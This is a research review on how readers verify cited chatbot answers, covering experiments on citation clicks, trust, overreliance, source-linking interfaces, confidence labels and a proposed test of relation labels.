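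This scheme doesn't distinguish compression from deduction, which GPT-4o often failed to tell apart in TROVE. Readers would lose little, since they can usually see whether a sentence contains a calculation. The scheme wouldn't help with omissions, because a sentence that leaves out the side effects can still belong in the middle row.

Nobody has tested how well people agree on these three marks either. People would probably disagree about whether "Of the 120 who took the drug, 40 got better" belongs in the middle or bottom row, because of the difference between "given" and "took".

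## Experiments on how readers check cited answers

Links, excerpts and labels can only help readers who use them, and the studies that recorded readers' behaviour found that most readers rarely looked at the sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates ask nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, questions such as why leaves change colour in the fall. The students had to judge each answer's accuracy, but their instructions didn't mention the references. The researchers recorded how often the students hovered over a reference, which usually brings up a preview, and how often they clicked on one.

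Hovering and clicking rates both stayed below 25% for every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction mostly averaged above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with poor references.

These figures don't establish that the students checked too little. It is unclear from the written results whether 12% is a share of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if 12% is a share of references, the students clicked about one per answer, which would be a decent spot check. Mouse records also don't show whether students already knew why leaves change colour or looked it up elsewhere. And the study doesn't report how many answers were wrong, so the students may have been right to be satisfied.

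Page layout also affects how often readers click on or hover over citations. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) had 372 people write essays with a chatbot that displayed its citations in one of four ways. People with collapsed citations clicked on the markers most, because they had to click to reveal anything. People with a sidebar of sources hovered over it 33 times on average. Neither count measures how carefully people compared an answer with its source.

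### Why an unopened citation can raise trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got citations to relevant web pages, while others got random citations from other people's questions.

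Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations raised trust more. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and hovering showed only the web address, so even this was a very light check.

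The citations were added after the answers were written, so they can't have improved the answers, but readers apparently treated them as evidence of how the answers were produced. A 17-year-old in a later interview study said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

Ding and colleagues offer two explanations. One comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, who described trust as a willingness not to monitor someone. A citation makes monitoring possible, which may reassure people who never check it. The other is social proof, the tendency to follow what others seem to endorse. Both habits work reasonably well with human authors, who risk their reputations if they cite a page that doesn't support their claims, but badly with software that can attach a page to any sentence.

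The effect was small, with the number of citations explaining less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. It is also less certain than it looks, because the analysis treats some 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten. People who checked citations trusted the answers less, but the experiment can't show whether checking lowered their trust or whether they checked because they already had doubts. When people hovered over random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as one without citations (7.55 against 7.73), so a glance at the address may be enough to remove the trust that a bad citation adds.

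### What readers catch when they check

Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer from an AI. (*Show me the evidence* (2026) also uses the word for leaving a decision to an AI system when that is inappropriate.) Trust ratings don't measure overreliance, because a reader can be right to trust an answer. To measure it, an experiment has to include wrong answers and count how often people accept them.

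In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how readers check cited answers. They took three articles about protecting threatened animals and had a model extract five facts from each, such as where the study took place and what it found. They then replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the right answer was that feeding predators cut nest losses from 53% to 22%, and the wrong answer was that it raised breeding success by 35%.

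The 162 participants, all from the United States, marked each answer as correct or incorrect. A third had the full article as a searchable PDF. Another third saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and the rest saw a model's explanation.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
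| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

(The last two rows are worked out from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.)

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups differed greatly in overreliance. People who read explanations accepted nearly everything, which was the right decision for 70% of the answers. They missed more than half of the errors, yet were as confident as the other two groups. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have had the best overall score, about 95%, while still missing most errors. A company that measured only overall accuracy could therefore choose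 the design that leads readers to miss the most errors.

The explanations were rather one-sided. The researchers instructed the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", but told participants that a different AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct. In fact the same model wrote both. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, but an explanation that gave both sides might have done less harm. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that the problem is more general. There, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation also reduced overreliance, presumably because they gave readers a reason to doubt it.

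People who saw the retrieved passages rejected about 16% of the right answers, perhaps because the three paragraphs didn't contain everything they needed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which three other ways of reducing overreliance each worked in some settings but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI.

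Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. For simple answers, such as a place or a piece of equipment, all three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations, and probably more accurate than people with passages, though the second difference could be chance. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating. The result is plausible, because a place name usually rests on a single sentence that a search can find, while a list of threats to an animal may draw on the whole article, and a reader can't tell from three paragraphs whether the list leaves one out.

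### Links between phrases and the source

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes an earlier design that puts an AI summary next to its full source document. When a reader hovers over a phrase in the summary, the matching words in the source light up. In the experiment, patients and other volunteers answered questions about medical notes with and without these links.

Some of the summaries contained real errors by GPT-4. On questions about those errors, people answered correctly 70% of the time with links and 12.5% without, and took an average of 1.8 minutes with links and 2.9 without. The study had only 20 usable participants, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. Links hardly changed participants' confidence. People misled by the summary felt about as sure as people who found the error, so readers can't rely on feeling certain to decide whether to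 check.

A language model generated the links. Doctors reviewed 159 of them and found that 129 were fully correct, 18 had slight differences in meaning and 12 were wrong. The researchers warn that a wrong link could make an unsupported claim look supported. Experts took 10 to 25 minutes per short note to correct the summaries and links by hand, which is too slow for most uses.

Links in the other direction, from the source to the summary, might help readers notice omissions. Holding down a key highlights every source passage that the summary covers, and leaves what it omits unhighlighted. In a report on the invented drug trial, an entirely unhighlighted page headed "Side effects" would be hard to overlook. The study didn't test whether readers noticed omissions this way.

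### Unfolding a citation one step at a time

Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, extended the idea to answers that cite many scientific papers, which are harder to put side by side. They first released the work in October 2025. Their interface lets readers look a little deeper with each click:

1. The reader clicks on a cited sentence, and the interface splits it into single claims.
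2. For a chosen claim, coloured bars show how many excerpts support it and how many contradict it, drawing on every paper the answer cites.
3. The reader opens the list of excerpts and picks one.
4. The paper opens at that passage, with a model's explanation of how the passage bears on the claim.
5. If the excerpt only reports what another paper found, the reader can expand it to see excerpts from that paper.

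The last step could expose errors that authors copy from one another, such as the misreadings of the 1980 letter on opioid addiction.

Fifteen graduate and medical students tried this interface and a chatbot for asking questions about the same papers. They had ten minutes with each to review the evidence for one claim, such as whether ChatGPT makes people's ideas less diverse. They then rewrote the claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who didn't know which interface they had used scored the rewritten claims 4.00 on average after the new interface and 2.87 after the chatbot. Claims rewritten after using the new interface were also more specific, more faithful to the evidence and more often correct, but didn't include significantly more evidence.

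Students opened a passage in its source a median of 20 times, or about once every 30 seconds. One student said that with the chatbot "the onus was on me to generate questions from the contradictory perspective". Of the eight revisions that included evidence on both sides, six were written with the new interface. So the bars may have helped by showing students that opposing evidence existed.

The students also recognised more of the evidence afterwards (51% against 17%), but that comparison is unfair because the researchers had picked the test items from the new interface. A single person graded the revisions. The study shows that readers can get more out of checking evidence, but it didn't test whether they would check without being asked, because everyone was told to review evidence and given the same ten minutes. The software is too slow for a working product, and the team had to find some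 of the papers by hand.

### Confidence labels and source icons

Other designs give readers a hint about the answer without showing any evidence. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151, all in the United States. In the experiment, each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong. The wrong physics answer multiplied two numbers instead of dividing them, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

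The researchers compared six versions of the screenshot:

- a small label with "high" or "low" confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of the sources
- source icons with a sentence on how far the sources agree
- no indicator

People trusted answers with the small label or the source icons slightly more than answers with a percentage. Many of the other differences, including those between answers with and without an indicator, were too small to distinguish from chance. All the differences disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

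The researchers marked answers as high or low confidence without regard to whether they were right. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. They rated right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63, so the marking affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

The experiment used screenshots, so participants couldn't click on anything, and it couldn't show whether indicators make people check. The survey relied on people's own reports. About 95% said they verified AI answers at least some of the time, most often by searching online or reviewing the sources, but only 14 of the 1,000 said they always did. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common methods. In the interviews, some people said that low confidence would prompt them to do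 more research. But one person took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer: "So I wouldn't need to do that."

### Which parts of a check each design takes over

The designs divide the steps of a check differently between the reader and the software.

| Design | Finding the passage | Comparing the words | Reading the context | Testing the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
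| Numbered citation | Reader | Reader | Reader | Reader |
| Retrieved passages | Software | Reader | Reader, but only within those paragraphs | Reader |
| Phrase links | Software | Reader, with both texts on screen | Reader, with the whole source on screen | Reader |
| Attribution gradients | Software | Reader, one claim at a time | Reader, with a model's explanation | Reader, with a model's explanation |
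| Explanation alone | Software | Software | Software | Software |
| Confidence label | Reader | Reader | Reader | Reader, if the label prompts a check |

The designs that helped readers catch errors did the searching and left the judgment to the reader. Irons and colleagues note the same pattern in older research on automation, where software that gathers information tends to help people, while software that recommends a decision makes them less likely to notice its mistakes. Attribution gradients also include a model's explanation, but show it beside the passage so the reader can compare the two.

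None of these designs helps much with the last column. If "The drug helps older people" links to the trial's results, the reader finds an accurate and relevant passage and may stop there without looking at the methods section or other trials.

### The missing test of relation labels

No published experiment seems to have given readers labels for how a text relates to its source and measured what they did with them. A label such as "goes beyond the source" could show readers where to look. Sarkar and colleagues, who proposed such labels, point out that existing tools mostly help people avoid factual errors. One of these tools, InkSync, highlights text that seems to contain new information and prompts the user to verify it. The closest work is on attribution gradients, which label evidence as supporting or contradicting and as direct or second-hand. But the study tested the whole interface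 at once, so the effect of the labels can't be isolated, and the researchers suggest "richer schemas" as future work.

A direct test could give readers short answers based on short reports, with a bonus for each correct decision about whether to accept a sentence. Some sentences would be sound. Others would have the kinds of fault that a yes-or-no checker often passes, such as a quotation without the placebo result, or a claim about all older people from a trial that excluded anyone with kidney disease. Every reader would have a link that opens the source at the cited passage, and four groups would see different things beside it:

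| Group | Beside the link |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | "Supported" |
| 3 | The relation in plain words, such as "Exact quote" or "Goes beyond the source" |
| 4 | What to check, such as "Who took part in the trial?" |

Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show whether the type of relation adds anything to a simple verdict. Comparing groups 3 and 4 would show whether readers know what to do with the label without the instruction.

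The researchers would record which parts of the source readers opened, how long they spent on each sentence, how many faulty sentences they caught and how many sound ones they rejected. The labels would be working if readers spent less time on quotations and more on generalisations, and caught more faults without rejecting more sound sentences. If readers just became suspicious of everything with a warning, they would reject more sound sentences.

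Some of the labels should be wrong on purpose, since software that assigns them will make mistakes, as GPT-4o did in TROVE. Readers should also be free to skip the sources, because a label has to work for people who don't check them too. Irons and colleagues left out responses from people who hadn't opened the supporting material, so their results describe only people who check.

Such a test wouldn't need to be very large. If labels raised the share of faulty sentences that readers caught from 40% to 55%, about 170 independent judgments of faulty sentences per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Judgments by the same person aren't fully independent, but a study the size of the one by Irons and colleagues, with 54 people per group, would probably be enough.

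### If readers check only a little

Better designs may matter little if few readers use them. Even peer reviewers, whose job includes checking citations, don't do much of it. In the survey for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, 88% of 203 peer reviewers named lack of time as an obstacle to verifying citations, and 63% had trouble finding the exact statement in the source. Readers who want a quick answer have less reason to check than reviewers do, even if a better design saves them 13 seconds per claim.

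The same survey suggests a reply. Reviewers already check citations for a paper's methods more thoroughly than those for its background, and the survey argues that tools should redirect this effort instead of asking for more. Suppose a report has 50 claims, five of them wrong, and a reader will check five. Choosing at random, the reader will find half an error on average. If a tool flags ten claims, including four of the wrong ones, and the reader checks five of the flagged claims at random, the average rises to two for the same amount of work.

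People seem willing to follow such flags. *RefVerifier* (2026) asked eleven people who had tried its citation checker whether they would re-check a citation marked "Not Supported", and the median answer was 7 on a 7-point scale. These answers only show what people said they would do, and false alarms could make them less willing to re-check. The tool sometimes marked a citation "Not Supported" because it could read only the first pages of a paywalled article, and one participant thought about a third of its "Partially Supported" verdicts should have been "Supported".

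Readers may treat unflagged claims as safe. In the example, the fifth wrong claim has no flag, so the reader is less likely to find it than if there were no flags at all. Labels that describe how a sentence relates to its source, such as "Exact quote", may carry less of this risk than verdicts, because they don't tell the reader that the sentence is true. The missing experiment could also measure whether readers understand the labels that way.

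Guiding readers on what to check also doesn't help those who don't check at all. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 114 of the 197 people who saw citations never hovered over any of them. These readers can see a warning only if it is in the sentence itself, such as a statement that everyone in the trial was between 60 and 75.
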